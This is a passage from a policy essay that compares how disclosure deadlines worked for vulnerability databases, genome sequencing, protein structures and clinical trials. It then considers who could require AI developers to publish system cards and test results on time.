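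NIST also had no strategic plan and no legal deadline. It agreed with the Inspector General's recommendations, though it considered the evaluation incomplete. The delays also affected the most urgent cases. NIST took longer than one working day on 34% of the 226 flaws that attackers were known to be using. That limit, which the Inspector General chose, is strict, but federal agencies have only two weeks to fix such flaws.

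By 2026, better management alone couldn't solve the problem of the growing number of flaws. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). The Inspector General expected more than 60,000 in 2026, but the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. That is about 9,500 a month, nearly twice what the full team could have processed.

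In April, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw and limited the work to the riskiest ones. It also gave up on most of the backlog from before March. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist (Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026)). This was probably the right decision, and NIST would have done better to make it in 2024, when it promised to finish everything by September.

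A public body that had to describe every new AI model could easily end up in the same position. It would need a rule for choosing which models to examine first and a budget that grew with the number of releases.

### Releasing the human genome every day

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set the shortest deadline. Biologists had traditionally kept their data private until they published a paper. In 1992 the project's American funders gave laboratories six months to deposit their genetic maps and early sequences in public databases. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders agreed to release human DNA sequence daily.

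The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. They had turned the agreement into formal policy by early 1998 (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018, *The Bermuda Triangle*). Laboratories that wanted to stay in the project had little choice but to comply. Germany, Japan and France had rules that conflicted with daily release, and had to exempt their scientists from them.

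The Human Genome Project's deadline was realistic because it covered only the sequence, not its interpretation. Laboratories had to release assembled stretches of more than 2,000 DNA letters within 24 hours and raw fragments within a week, according to The Scientist's *Revisiting Bermuda*. Scientists could still write papers about their data later, and between 1998 and 2003 the project revised the rules to protect their credit for it. Daily release also helped the laboratories check one another's work and avoid sequencing the same stretch twice.

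There is less evidence on how consistently the laboratories met the deadline. Maxson Jones and colleagues write that the laboratories "presumably" released data within 24 hours, and describe the principles as "aspirational and flexible" in practice. The sequences did become public long before the papers, which was the main aim. But the practice didn't spread to all of genetics, and the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* describes how later work fell short of it. Laboratories outside the project don't all depend on the same two funders, and data from identifiable patients raise privacy problems that the reference genome largely avoided.

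Before publishing a paper about a protein's structure, journals require authors to deposit the positions of the protein's atoms in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from the 1970s. The archive gives each entry a code, so an editor can check quickly that it exists. Authors may keep the entry private until the paper comes out, but the rule ensures that readers of the paper can examine the structure for themselves.

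### What the successful deadlines had in common

| Arrangement | Deadline | What people lose if they are late | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals' registration rule | 13 September 2005 for trials under way | Publication in the member journals | Register grew by 73% in five months |
| US law on trial results | One year | Up to $10,000 or more a day, after several warnings | 41% on time in 2019; no fines on the FDA's list |
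| Accelerated approval before 2022 | Set for each drug | Approval already granted | Some trials had no patients a year later |
| Accelerated approval since 2022 | Trial under way before approval, if the FDA requires it | The approval itself | At least one refusal; effect on completion unknown |
| Project Zero | 90 days | Secrecy about the flaw | 85% fixed in time, 97.5% with the extension |
| National Vulnerability Database | NIST's own target of September 2024 | Nothing | Backlog doubled |
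| Human Genome Project | 24 hours | A place in the project | Sequence public long before papers; punctuality uncertain |
| Protein structures | Before the paper appears | Publication | Editors can check every paper |

Where deadlines worked, someone controlled something the author wanted, and outsiders could check the date. A public record, such as the date on a trial's registration or the arrival of new DNA sequences in the databases, usually showed who was late.

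The law on trial results suggests that a deadline and a public record aren't enough to get all results reported. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public website from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford, lists overdue trials, ranks the organisations responsible and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The institute built it because the FDA wasn't publishing this information. The website has made the problem much easier to see, but nearly 30% of results were still missing in 2026. Compliance might have been worse without it, but nobody has measured this.

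Control isn't enough either if its holder uses it too late. The FDA had the same power over drug companies before and after 2022, but after 2022 it could insist on the trial while the company was still waiting for approval. Medical research funders have a similar opportunity, because the National Institutes of Health can refuse new grants to researchers who haven't reported their earlier trials. Refusing a grant would be easier to enforce than a fine, since the researcher has to apply for new money.

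These are a few well-known cases, and the successful deadlines mostly required something that already existed, such as a trial plan or a DNA sequence. Project Zero is the exception, because repairing software takes substantial work. An AI developer that has decided to launch a model should already have test results, so publishing them is closer to depositing a sequence than to running a new trial. Polishing a 200-page report takes longer, and a rule could allow more time for that.

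### Who could set a deadline for AI developers

Medical journals can't do it. Independent researchers need them, but AI companies don't.

Large customers, such as hospital groups and government departments, are in a better position because they could decline to buy a model until its developer has published a system card that names the version on sale. A single hospital has little influence over a company with millions of subscribers. The journal editors succeeded partly because they acted together, so an author couldn't simply go to another leading journal, and because they gave a year's notice. Buyers could do the same with standard contract terms. This would work best for models sold to organisations and would have much less effect on free chatbots.

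Cloud services that sell models from several developers could refuse to list any model without a card. They see every release and could check the version as well as the date. But the biggest cloud companies also build their own models or have invested in the developers, and a service that refused a popular model would lose customers to its competitors. Hugging Face could also require cards from people who share models on its site, though with only a basic automated check, many would probably post nearly empty cards, like the blank entries in the trials register.

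Regulators have stronger powers. The EU's AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model, but most of the reports it receives aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which developers are late. California's reports are public, but any fine comes after the release. In this respect, California's system resembles the clinical trials law more than the journals' rule. Based on the FDA's experience, the state could publish a list of late reports and fine developers without first giving them a chance to catch up.

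An outside tester who finds a fault through public access could follow Project Zero's example by reporting it to the developer with a deadline and publishing the finding when the deadline passes. Testers who get early access usually can't, because they sign confidentiality agreements and depend on the developer for access to the next model. If the fault is dangerous, such as a technique that gets a model to help with biological weapons, testers who publish this way would have to withhold the method even after the deadline, since a developer can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. They could still publish the model's name, the date of the report and whether the developer had responded.

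Anyone could start keeping the public record now. It would need the date when outsiders first used each model, the date of the first report, the version the report covers and the date of every later change. Developers' pages often give only the latest revision date, so someone would have to save a copy of each version on the day it appears. The Oxford researchers were able to build their website because ClinicalTrials.gov already held the dates for every registered trial, and AI has no equivalent register.
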